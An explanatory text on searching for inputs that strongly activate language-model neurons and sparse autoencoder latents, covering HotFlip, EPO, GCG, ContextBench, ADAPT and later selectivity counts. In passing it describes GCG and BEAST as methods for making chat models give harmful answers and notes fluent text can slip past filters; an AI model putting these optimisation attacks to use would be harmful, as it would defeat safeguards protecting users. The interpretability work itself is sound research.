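### Estimating the effect of a swap

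The alternative is to use real tokens at every step, so the search considers only texts the model could receive. But a 12-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 600,000 one-token swaps, and running the model on all of them to choose one would take far too long.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effect of every swap from one forward and one backward pass. Let e_old be the embedding of the current token and g the gradient of the activation with respect to that embedding. If the activation were linear in the embedding, moving to a new embedding e_new would change it by exactly the dot product of the move and the gradient. For a real network this is an approximation:

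f(e_new) ≈ f(e_old) + (e_new − e_old) · g

The estimated gain from the swap is therefore

gain ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Suppose g is (0.5, −1), e_old is (1, 1), and the two possible replacements are A and B. Switching to A changes the embedding by (2, −1), so the predicted gain is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.0. The table shows the same calculation for B, along with invented results from running the model.

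| Token | Embedding | Change from e_old | Predicted gain | Gain when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (2, −1) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| B | (0, −2) | (−1, −3) | 2.5 | −0.3 |

The estimate is higher for B, but B lowers the activation, so the search keeps A. A program that chose swaps by estimate alone would have picked B and ended with a lower activation than it started with.

The term e_old · g is the same for every replacement at a given position, so ranking the candidates requires only e_new · g, which is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. One matrix multiplication computes this value for every token in the vocabulary. These values are the entries of the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, and Ebrahimi and colleagues write the gain as the difference between two of them. This method resembles ranking the vocabulary by a feature's encoder direction, which uses only the weights. But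 g includes the effect of every layer and of the surrounding text, so the gradient-based ranking changes with the text.

HotFlip was originally designed to fool classifiers that read text one character at a time. In one news sentence, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. On average, changing about 4% of the characters was enough to fool the classifier at a confidence of at least 50%. The formula works for any quantity with a gradient. For example, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find token swaps that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy of the model.

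Finding a swap that fools a classifier is easier than finding the best swap, which the gradient estimate often misses. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared estimated with true rankings of swaps when constructing texts to mislead a search system. The swap with the highest estimated rank was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time, which is far better than chance in a large vocabulary. For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, as described earlier, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the top 1,024 ranks.

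These errors occur partly because the change in embedding is large. In the invented example, B is about 3.2 units from the old embedding and A only about 2.2. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, therefore restricts its search to a small neighbourhood of tokens. This improves the estimates but could exclude the token that matters, since good tokens need not have good neighbours, as the neuron that responds to "for" shows. The more common solution is to use the estimates to make a long shortlist, then run the model on many of the candidates.

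A search that picks a token position at random and finds no improvement there may later pick the same position again and repeat the same tests. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* avoids this by ranking the estimates for all positions together.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues based fluent dreaming on this estimate. For a text t, their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

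L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ H(t)

where f(t) is the feature's activation, H(t) is the text's cross-entropy, and λ is the strength of the fluency penalty. To get H(t), a language model reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. H(t) is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so improbable tokens raise it.

Two texts that EPO found for the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B show how λ affects which text scores higher. The readable text, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The garbled text, "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,", has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled text scores higher with λ at 0.1 (9.34 compared with 6.99), but the readable text scores higher with λ at 1 (3.86 compared with 2.00).

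No single value of λ suits every feature, because some features need stranger text than others. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons. The table gives results for three of them, and the limit of 4.6 on cross-entropy is their cutoff for a fairly fluent text. (They state it as a perplexity of 100, which is the same thing on another scale.)

| Neuron | Highest activation with cross-entropy below 4.6 | Highest activation overall | Cross-entropy of the overall highest |
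|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 12.0 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 8.0 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 9.6 |

Fairly fluent text took the layer 12 neuron to 73% of its highest activation but the layer 7 neuron to only 6%. A penalty that works well for one would be a poor choice for the other. EPO therefore uses eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. It works as follows:

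1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each text, run the model forwards and backwards and use the HotFlip estimate to rank the vocabulary at every position. The gradient is that of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty. Keep the top 512 tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 children from each text. A child is a copy in which a token from the shortlist replaces the existing token at one random position.
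4. Run the model on all 256 children to get their activations and cross-entropies.
5. For each value of λ, keep the child with the highest L_λ. The same child may win for several values.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after 300 rounds.

A full search tests 8 × 32 × 300, or 76,800, candidates in about 200 seconds. In each round, the gradient is used to narrow the 600,000 possible swaps for a text to 6,144. The search then tests 32 of these, chosen at random, and selects which to keep based on the model's actual response. The gradient estimate therefore only has to produce a shortlist with a higher share of good swaps than the whole vocabulary, even if it is inaccurate for particular tokens.

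The output is a range of texts, from fluent ones with low activations to garbled ones with high activations. Thompson and colleagues call this range a Pareto frontier because, for each text on it, the search found no other that was both more fluent and more activating. A researcher can decide how much strangeness to accept after seeing the results. In the Pile, 12-token slices have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as within the range of natural text. These values are higher than for longer texts because the model has little context for predicting the first few tokens.

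These searches easily get stuck on a text that no single swap improves, so EPO restarts every 30 rounds. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best text for that value, and discards the rest. The range of texts is much worse right after a restart, but within about ten rounds it is usually better than before.

Restarts do not fully solve the problem. Suppose the feature responds to a word that the tokenizer splits into two tokens. Swapping in either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects both swaps, even though making them together would increase both fluency and activation. Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens, or averaging the gradient over several neighbouring tokens to make the estimate more reliable.

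The length of the shortlist involves a similar trade-off. In their rough experience, a shorter list makes the search converge faster but makes the text much less fluent. They used 32 tokens per position in their work on attacking models and 512 here, but did not tune the settings systematically.

EPO with one text instead of eight and no fluency penalty is the same as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an earlier algorithm for finding text that makes a chat model produce harmful answers. GCG's texts are usually gibberish, which is a serious drawback for someone trying to learn what a feature responds to, though it matters little to an attacker who only wants the answer.

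### The "example" neuron and its neighbours

The most detailed test of EPO is on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to "for example" and similar phrases. Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times from different random texts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5.

This variation makes a single run of the search unreliable. The worst of the 60 runs stopped at 2.4, well below the activation of about 5 at which example-related phrases begin to dominate, so it might have revealed no connection to examples. Running the search 60 times takes about three hours and twenty minutes on one graphics card, which is practical for a single neuron but would take years for thousands of features.

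The table lists some of the triggers, all at or near the end of a 12-token text.

| Trigger | Cross-entropy of the text | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "ex. if" | 3.49 | 6.29 |
| "ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "so for example", in a garbled text | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "example,", in a garbled text | 8.16 | 10.16 |
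| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The search also found "exmaple", "ie for example" and "so for eged example". The misspellings and the Spanish word show that the neuron does not depend on one particular token. "For exampl," activates the neuron more than several correctly spelled texts do.

The table gives less support to the idea that combined phrases activate the neuron more strongly than single ones. The two highest activations come from ordinary phrases in garbled texts, and "ie example, if" activates the neuron less than the plain "so for example" at a similar cross-entropy. The surrounding text also has a large effect, since "so for example" has an activation of 7.34 in one text and 10.13 in another. A fair test would keep the first part of the text fixed and compare "i.e.", "for example" and "i.e. for example" at the end.

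Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's texts with the neuron's top examples from the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for natural text, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the dataset examples did, so its advantage on this neuron does not come only from gibberish. EPO's 60 runs involve about 55 million tokens of candidate text, roughly a ninth of the 500 million in the dataset search, though the backward passes add to the computation.

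Higher activations do not always make a feature easier to understand. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO again found texts with higher activations than the strongest dataset example, which reached 4.6, but even the highest-activating texts had no single theme. The neuron seemed to respond to words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and to the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues say they could not easily decipher its behaviour and that the search provided only a little evidence about what it does.

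A check that resembles a set of controlled edits showed where in the text the layer 3 neuron's triggers are. At each position, the program uses the gradient to choose 32 promising replacement tokens and runs the model with each one. If even the best replacement greatly lowers the activation, the feature needs that token or one very close to it. If only the worst replacement lowers it, the position matters but several tokens will do. The last few tokens mattered most for the layer 3 neuron, while earlier context also mattered for one neuron in layer 17.

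This check separates the trigger from the filler, which may make up most of a 12-token text. But like leave-one-out removal, it changes one token at a time, so it can miss a trigger that appears twice.

A broader comparison is less favourable to EPO. Thompson and colleagues looked for texts that moved the model's internal state as far as possible along each of 50 random directions at each of seven layers. When fluency did not matter, EPO beat both 1,024 random texts and a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they considered only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the results were broadly similar, with the dataset scan slightly ahead.

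For these directions, EPO's advantage came from unnatural text. It is unclear how far this applies to learned features. Still, this experiment covers 350 directions, while the detailed comparison at equal fluency covers one neuron, so it would be unwise to assume that EPO can usually find fluent text with higher activation than any text in a large dataset.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

Thompson and colleagues recommended applying EPO to SAE latents because latents should be less polysemantic than neurons, but they did not try it themselves. Another team did in 2024, in GPT-2 small and the first version of Gemma 2B.

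The team's first target was a GPT-2 latent that seems to respond to text about legalizing or decriminalizing something. On the first attempt, EPO produced a mostly readable text with a higher activation than any of the top examples. However, those examples came from only about 3 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Thompson and colleagues searched, so a larger corpus might well have contained a stronger example. The EPO text also had the same theme, so it confirmed the existing description of the latent but didn't reveal a new kind of trigger.

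A harder task was to activate both this latent and one for the comic-book character Wonder Woman on the same token. A dataset is unlikely to contain a text that does this, because few people write about both subjects at once. The team first spent a few minutes trying to write one by hand. One attempt mentioned Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis and ended in "Wonder-weed", but the Wonder Woman latent activated on "Wonder-" and the legalization latent on "weed".

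EPO did find a text in which both latents had high activations at one token, though neither reached its maximum. The team had to make the fluency penalty very weak to achieve this. They also had to choose how to combine the two activations, because adding them lets the search raise one and ignore the other. For example, activations of 10 and 0 have the same sum as 5 and 5. They settled on a formula that strongly favours balance:

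(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

where a and b are the two activations after adding a constant and setting any negative result to zero. The constant gives the search a gradient even when a latent is off. Without it, 10 and 0 would score 10, while 5 and 5 would score 5,120.

For Gemma, the team wrote their own version of EPO, with texts of 20 tokens, 128 children per text and 750 rounds. It tried 768,000 candidates per latent, ten times as many as the original. The texts mostly matched what the top examples suggested. For a latent that responds to the word "quite", the highest-scoring texts repeated the word many times, and more fluent, lower-scoring texts were more informative.

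The result differed for one latent, number 10681. Its top examples had suggested that it responds to statements that something is prohibited, but the generated texts were more about meetings, so the team concluded that their first reading was wrong. Search methods are meant to allow this kind of correction, but the evidence here is thin because it rests on the team's impression of a few texts. They could have tested the new reading by comparing the latent's activations on ordinary sentences about meetings with no prohibition and about prohibitions with no meeting.

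Such a test is especially important here because the Gemma scores are dot products without the SAE's bias or scaling, not raw activations. The scores also use the latent's decoder vector, but the encoder determines whether the latent activates. The two vectors often point in similar directions, but a text can score well on one and less well on the other.

This may explain a misleading result for another Gemma latent, which responds when the same token appears several times. One of its highest-scoring texts contained the fragment "shenan", as in "shenanigans", only once. The team suspect that the search chose it because the latent's decoder vector makes "shenan" more likely as the next token. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the embedding of a token that the decoder vector promotes points partly along that vector. Including such a token would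 raise the dot product even if the latent did not respond to it.

Odd fragments can also come from the fluency penalty. Gemma's predictions for the first token of a text concentrated on a few strange tokens, including "increa", "secon" and "maneu", so the penalty treated them as fluent and they kept appearing at the start of the generated texts. The team fixed this by putting the standard opening of a user's message before every candidate. A fragment in the middle of a text, such as "shenan", should instead be tested with a controlled edit, by comparing the latent's raw activation before and after.

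## How well text search performs on sparse autoencoder latents

Earlier experiments tested Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) on a few features at a time, too few to show how often it succeeds. Two later benchmarks tested it on large sets of SAE latents, alongside Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which makes the same gradient-guided swaps without a fluency penalty. EPO performed far better than GCG in one benchmark and worse in the other.

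### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues chose 205 latents for their benchmark, ContextBench, 102 of them from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted the latents by three properties. Density is the share of tokens on which a latent is active, vocabulary diversity is the range of words or concepts that activate it, and locality is how concentrated the activation is. For example, a latent for question marks is active on single tokens, while one for French may stay active for a whole paragraph. Each property has three levels, which makes 27 combinations, and the benchmark has at least four latents for each combination. It leaves out latents active on fewer than one token in 100,000, although a dataset search is least informative for these.

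Each method starts three times from random pieces of web text and makes 150 rounds of changes to a 36-token text. The score is the highest activation at any token, and only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count. The same limits exclude about a fifth of the dataset examples.

EPO's best text beat the top dataset example on 95.1% of latents and beat GCG's best text on 92.4%. A breakdown for the 102 Gemma latents gives nearly the same percentages. In that breakdown, GCG beat the top dataset example on 68.8% of latents, and GPT-4o, given the latent's description and top examples, did so on 17.3%. GCG produced text within the cross-entropy limits for only 80 of the 102 latents, so the comparison with EPO excludes the other 22.

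The size of EPO's advantage is harder to determine. Graham and colleagues divide each score by the dataset maximum, and on this scale EPO's texts average 3.11 and the dataset examples 0.85. Some scores are negative, which is impossible for the activation of a JumpReLU latent, so they are not activation ratios and probably leave out the latent's threshold. One dataset example also scores 35 times the supposed dataset maximum, so that maximum may come from a separate measurement. The win rates are more trustworthy, because dividing two scores by the same number doesn't change which is higher. But if both texts are below the threshold, the latent is inactive on both and a win means little.

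Graham and colleagues also tested two extensions of EPO. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current texts and their scores every 50 rounds and writes similar texts, which replace some of the population. GPT-4o does not see the latent's description or its dataset examples, so it can infer what activates the latent only from the search results.

Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that seem to matter most, which are the quarter with the highest activations. Each remaining token has a 25% chance of being frozen too. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then replaces the others. In a 36-token text, EPO-Inpainting freezes nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, and LLaDA replaces about 20.

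On the Gemma latents, EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO 60% of the time and lost 37% of the time. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO 57% of the time and lost 38%. The confidence interval for its win rate is 47% to 66%, so its advantage could be due to chance. Both extensions add little running time. One round of EPO takes about a second, and calling LLaDA ten times in a search adds less than six seconds in total.

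The search led to better descriptions of two latents. One is the latent for the number "1" described earlier. The other latent's top examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but EPO and its extensions found texts about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly, so its description should cover famous people more generally.

The celebrity case is more interesting for finding unexpected inputs because the top examples themselves gave too narrow a picture. For the number latent, the fault may have been only in the written description. Graham and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not count how many descriptions the search would change. Comparing the raw activations before and after replacing a living star's name with that of someone long dead, in an otherwise identical sentence, would strengthen the celebrity case.

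### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on SAE latents and found that the result depended heavily on the starting text and that searches often got stuck. They designed ADAPT to deal with both problems. It combines gradient-guided swaps with beam search, which builds a text token by token without using gradients.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam. At each step, it extends every text with several likely next tokens from the language model's predictions, measures the latent's activation on each result, and keeps the texts with the highest activations. With three texts and four extensions of each, for example, it tests 12 texts and keeps three. Running the model on a text gives both the latent's activation and the predictions for the next step, so the search needs no backward pass. BEAST, a 2024 method for attacking chat models, works this way.

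Adding tokens only at the end of the text works poorly when the search measures the latent's activation at the last token. If a latent responds only to "harbour", it is inactive whenever the text ends in another word, so the search keeps adding "harbour" and never improves the words before it. ADAPT's beam search therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of the text.

ADAPT begins with 5,000 one-token texts and runs several separate beam searches, which supply the starting texts for three groups. It then changes the texts over 25 rounds. Each round is equally likely to use gradient-guided swaps or replacements drawn from the language model's own predictions. The prediction rounds need no gradient, so ADAPT can work on 20 texts in them instead of ten.

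Each group keeps its two best texts. The remaining places go to the texts that improve most on their own group's previous best, but no group may take more than twice its proportional share. Without such a rule, near-copies of one early success could fill the whole population. The search also applies a fluency penalty, which starts small and grows as the search proceeds.

The benchmark uses 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between layers 3 and 25, chosen by the same three properties as in ContextBench. Most texts have ten tokens. The benchmark measures activation at the last token and doesn't filter texts for fluency. The table shows how often the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column.

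| Method | Against GCG | Against BEAST | Against EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

ADAPT's mean activation ratio roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method in all six layers. GCG was the best of the older methods in the early layers but did worse in later ones, where BEAST slightly overtook it. ADAPT's ratio varied less with depth. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents, which is a good reason to combine them.

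GCG still beat ADAPT on 29.6% of latents, so someone studying a single latent might as well run both. A search takes around 80 seconds on one graphics card. Cardoso and colleagues did not test ADAPT with each part removed in turn, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the beam search, the mixed swaps or the separate groups.

In a small additional experiment, ADAPT searched for texts that activate two latents at the same token, using the balanced objective from the Wonder Woman experiment. For a latent about Marvel films and one about magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet", which refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark. This is impossible for pairs of latents that each need a different specific token in the same position.

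### How reliable the search steps are

Cardoso and colleagues also tested the steps that GCG relies on. The test described earlier covered the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, but they also tried tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. In that wider sample, successful swaps were more common among tokens that ranked well by gradient. The gradient therefore helps to choose a shortlist, but a token's rank within the shortlist is a weak predictor of whether the swap will work.

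Ranking by gradient also misses some useful replacements. Many of the successful replacements drawn from the language model's predictions ranked near the top by gradient, but others, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked near the very bottom. A search that relies only on the gradient would almost never try these tokens, which supports ADAPT's use of both kinds of swap.

Another experiment compared two kinds of starting text for GCG. It used 50 latents from the last three of the six layers, weighted toward those that had been difficult for GCG. For each latent, GCG ran three times from a text written by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens.

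Three runs from the same text often reached different final activations. The median gap between the highest and lowest was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. For a latent with a maximum of 40, that is a gap of 8, such as between 32 for the best run and 24 for the worst. The runs differ only in the random choice of positions and tokens to try, which is enough to lead them to different local maxima.

The fluent start led to a higher activation than the random one 62% of the time. But this experiment used only one fluent text and one random string, and Cardoso and colleagues picked them because they had been the best and worst of the six starting texts in the main benchmark, so the fluent text was already likely to do better. Comparing many texts of each kind would show whether fluency itself makes a starting text better.

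### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GCG beats EPO on 63.2% of latents in the ADAPT benchmark, but EPO beats GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. The benchmarks differ in several ways that affect this comparison.

| Setting | ContextBench | ADAPT benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Three separate prompts | Six separate prompts |
| EPO | Three populations of eight | One population of six |
| Tokens per text | 36 | 10, or 8 to 15 for EPO |
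| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Activation read at | Any token | Last token |
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy of 3 to 9 | All |
| Gemma layers | 14 and above | Six layers from 3 to 25 |

The fluency filter probably explains some of EPO's advantage over GCG, but not all of it. About 90% of EPO's texts for the Gemma latents in ContextBench fall within the filter's limits, compared with about 41% of GCG's, so the filter often discards GCG's strongest texts. But when all texts count, EPO's still average 3.33 on the scale that Graham and colleagues use, compared with 2.18 for GCG's, even though EPO is designed to keep some fluent texts with lower activations.

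The number of independent prompts probably matters more. In the ADAPT benchmark, where GCG wins, it runs six separate times and the best result counts. EPO also has six texts, but they compete with one another, and Cardoso and colleagues note that they soon become slight variations of a single text. GCG therefore has six chances to avoid a poor local peak, while EPO has roughly one. In ContextBench, where EPO wins, both methods start three times, but within each start EPO develops eight texts and GCG develops one.

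Another result from ContextBench fits this explanation. When the target was the mean activation over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of the Gemma latents, even with the fluency filter. Graham and colleagues scored about 23 GCG texts per latent for this target, compared with three when the target was the highest activation, while the number of EPO texts rose only from about eight to about 12. This comparison does not separate the effect of scoring more texts from that of changing the target, which may also have helped GCG.

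The filter is also stricter on shorter texts. Suppose a trigger consists of five odd tokens with a cross-entropy of 15 each, and every other token has a cross-entropy of 4. A text of 36 tokens averages about 5.5 and passes the filter, but a text of ten tokens averages 9.5 and fails. A longer text can contain a strange trigger and still pass if the filler is fluent, which EPO's penalty encourages. Taking the highest activation at any token also helps, because the trigger doesn't have to come last.

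The scale of the activations also differs. Thompson and colleagues chose EPO's settings for features with activations about as large as the cross-entropy, and they warn that other features need different settings. With a penalty strength of 3, a rise of 1 in cross-entropy cancels out a rise of 3 in activation. A rise of 3 is large for a latent with a dataset maximum of 5 but negligible for one with a maximum of 300. ContextBench divides activations by the dataset maximum during the search, so that the penalty has a similar effect on every latent. The objective that Cardoso and colleagues give for EPO doesn't include this step, which may have put EPO at a disadvantage on some latents.

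ContextBench takes its Gemma latents only from the later layers of the network, whereas GCG did best in the early layers on the ADAPT benchmark. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of the fluency penalty. Isolating it would require comparing both methods with the same starting points, number of independent prompts and number of model runs, and reporting results with and without the filter.

### Does the text need to be fluent?

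There are two main arguments for preferring fluent text. Thompson and colleagues point out that most possible token sequences are gibberish, so a search that optimizes only for activation will usually return gibberish. Graham and colleagues add that fluent text is more likely to be understandable and to represent a general pattern of inputs.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that these arguments apply to latents. Much of this research began with attacks on chat models, where an attacker needs fluent text to get past filters that block gibberish. A text can also produce a harmful answer in many ways, some of which have little to do with its meaning. A search on a latent, by contrast, specifies which part of the model should respond, so they expect a high activation to be informative even without a penalty.

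A penalty might help by keeping the search away from poor local peaks among meaningless texts. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding penalties of four strengths, from 0.3 to 9, to GCG on the 50 mostly difficult latents. Stronger penalties led to lower activations. However, these penalties applied throughout the search, while ADAPT's becomes strong only in later rounds, so the experiment does not show whether ADAPT's penalty does any harm.

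They also tested whether a penalty makes the texts easier for people to interpret. Three raters, including one of the researchers, judged texts for 60 latents, which were the same 50 plus ten for which a search had exceeded the dataset maximum. For each latent, the raters saw a description, the top examples, and one text each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT, in random order. They scored each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). The raters agreed fairly well (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

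For GCG, the correlation between activation and interpretability was 0.645, so activation explains about 42% of the variation in ratings. Texts whose activation exceeded the dataset maximum were nearly always interpretable, even though the search did not optimize for fluency. The relationship was weaker at lower activations. Adding the penalty to GCG did not clearly improve the ratings, but ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than GCG's.

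This is good evidence that a garbled text can still contain a recognizable trigger, but the raters already knew what to look for. Someone who knows that a latent responds to magnets can easily spot "magnetism" among random fragments. A researcher studying an unexplained latent has to infer the concept from the fragments alone, which is much harder. A better test would show people only the generated texts and ask them to predict which new sentences activate the latent.

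The rating scale also gives higher scores to texts that repeat patterns from the dataset examples. A familiar pattern in another language can get at most a 4, and a real trigger unrelated to the top examples might get a 1. The correlation therefore shows that strongly activating texts tend to recover known patterns, but it doesn't measure how well people recognize new ones. Choosing ten extra latents for their high activations may also have made the correlation larger than it would be in a random sample.

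ADAPT's higher ratings are not evidence against fluency either. ADAPT uses tokens that the language model considers likely in its starting texts and in half of its rounds of swaps, and it also has a fluency penalty. Its texts may be easier to interpret partly because they are closer to ordinary language.

The value of fluent text also depends on the latent. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with Gemma in which a latent for warnings about explicit material seemed to depend on only a few tokens just before the point where it was active. A stronger penalty easily made the rest of the text more fluent, but the added words did not help explain the latent. Readable text should be more useful for a latent that depends on the topic of a whole paragraph, because the surrounding words are part of what activates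 it.

Current evidence gives little reason to penalize disfluent text from the start of a search if the aim is to find a strong trigger. Fluency matters more for determining whether the latent would respond in normal use. Garbled text can't show this even if it is easy to read, so researchers still have to test the likely trigger in ordinary sentences.

### What a failed search does not prove

A search that finds no text that strongly activates a latent may have missed a trigger. If each run has a 10% chance of finding a particular trigger, six independent runs would all miss it 53% of the time, and even 30 runs would all miss it about 4% of the time. The real chance per run is usually unknown and varies greatly between latents.

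More runs don't help much if nothing guides the search towards the trigger. Swapping one token at a time may never produce a trigger that needs two tokens together, such as the split word described earlier. Cardoso and colleagues compare searching for a latent with a single rare trigger token to looking for a needle in a haystack. A ten-token text also can't activate a latent that needs several paragraphs of context, however long the search runs.

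Some failures come from the rules for counting a success. In ContextBench, GCG had no eligible text for 22 of the 102 Gemma latents because its texts were outside the cross-entropy limits, though they may have activated the latents strongly. In the ADAPT benchmark, a text counts as a failure if it activates the latent strongly at its fifth token but not at its last.

The dataset can help measure how often a search misses texts that activate a latent. If the best text found has an activation ratio below 1, the search has certainly missed something, because the dataset contains a text with a higher activation. A researcher could also take a latent with two known kinds of trigger and count how many runs find each. If nearly every run finds both, failing to find a third kind is some evidence that none exists within the lengths and positions searched, but it is very weak evidence if most runs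 find only one.

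## How selective features turn out to be

A successful search proves that a feature has a certain trigger, but not how much of the feature's ordinary activity comes from that trigger. Measuring that share requires counting activations over a stated dataset.

### A worked count

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens of a corpus and its top examples are nearly all about sailing. A patient reader goes through all 1,000 tokens and gets these (invented) totals:

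| Tokens | Number | About sailing | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 strongest | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| The other 950 | 950 | 380 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 429 | 43% |

Most of the tokens that activate the sailing latent have nothing to do with sailing, although the latent looks nearly perfect to someone who reads only its top examples. If the corpus contains 2,000 tokens about sailing and the latent is active on 429 of them, its sensitivity is 21%.

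Even at 43% selectivity, the latent is far from random. Only 2,000 of the corpus's million tokens, or 0.2%, are about sailing, so a token that activates the latent is over 200 times as likely to be about sailing as a token picked at random. Sailing's share is higher still if tokens are weighted by activation. If the 50 strongest tokens have an average activation of 30 and the others average 3, whether or not they are about sailing, then sailing accounts for 60% of the latent's total activation. These figures apply only to this corpus, and the count is worth repeating on others because the top sentences for some BERT neurons changed theme between collections.

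If a search produces a text about knots that activates the latent more than anything in the corpus, then the latent has a trigger that the top examples did not show. Every share in the table stays the same, though, because an optimized text has no natural frequency. The search could produce a thousand more texts about knots, and counting them would only measure how long the search ran.

The new text can, however, suggest a better description. If 300 of the 571 unexplained tokens are about knots, "sailing or knots" has a selectivity of 73%. But if 6,000 tokens in the corpus fit this wider description, its sensitivity is only 12%. Selectivity and sensitivity therefore need to be measured again when a search corrects a description, as when one was widened from recent celebrities to famous people in general.

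### Selectivity by activation level

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made such a count for a latent that responds to Arabic script. They scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic text than in the training data overall. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic's share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

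Some apparent errors at low activations are errors in the score rather than the latent. Bricken and colleagues examined a grid of examples for a latent that responds to DNA sequences. In all but two of the cases where the latent and the score disagreed, the latent was active on a real DNA sequence that the score didn't count, for instance because it contained a space, as in "TGG AGT".

They chose these latents because they could identify the text in question with simple scores. For a broader sample, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He divided each one's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and judged how well the examples in each interval fitted a single explanation. He rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed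 quite interpretable. Examples from higher intervals fitted their explanations better than those from lower ones.

A latent may activate weakly on unrelated text because its direction is slightly off. Suppose sailing has the direction (1, 0) in the internal state, but the latent's learned direction is (0.95, 0.31). A strong sailing signal of (10, 0) gives a dot product of 9.5, while an unrelated signal of (0, 3) gives 0.93. If the latent's threshold is below 0.93, the unrelated text also activates it, but only at the bottom of its range.

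*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first version 2024) extended this work from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. Its best-known latents respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. The named concept was present in most places where these latents were active, but its relevance to the text varied.

If a feature's weakest activations are its least selective, removing them should make it more selective. TopK in effect does this by setting small activations to zero. Gao and colleagues tested the effect with an improved version of Neuron to Graph, the method that describes a feature by token patterns. The patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, and their precision was at least 0.9 times as high. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents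 have fewer spurious activations.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) observe in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many SAE latents are interpretable only when strongly active. They trained SAEs whose activations are all either zero or one, so that a latent has no weak activations to carry unrelated information. The latents became easier to interpret, but the SAEs reconstructed the internal state less accurately and contained more latents that were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. When the interpretability scores were adjusted for how often latents are active, ordinary SAEs did slightly better. They suggest that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove. At the least, their result means that average selectivity could rise because different latents are active most often, so comparisons between SAEs should account for frequency.

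There is still no standard score for selectivity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists three existing measures of how consistently a latent responds to one concept and adds a fourth, which requires neither labelled concepts nor a separate model to judge similarity. With a simple count at several activation levels, readers can see what the measure leaves out.

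### When measures of the same neuron disagree

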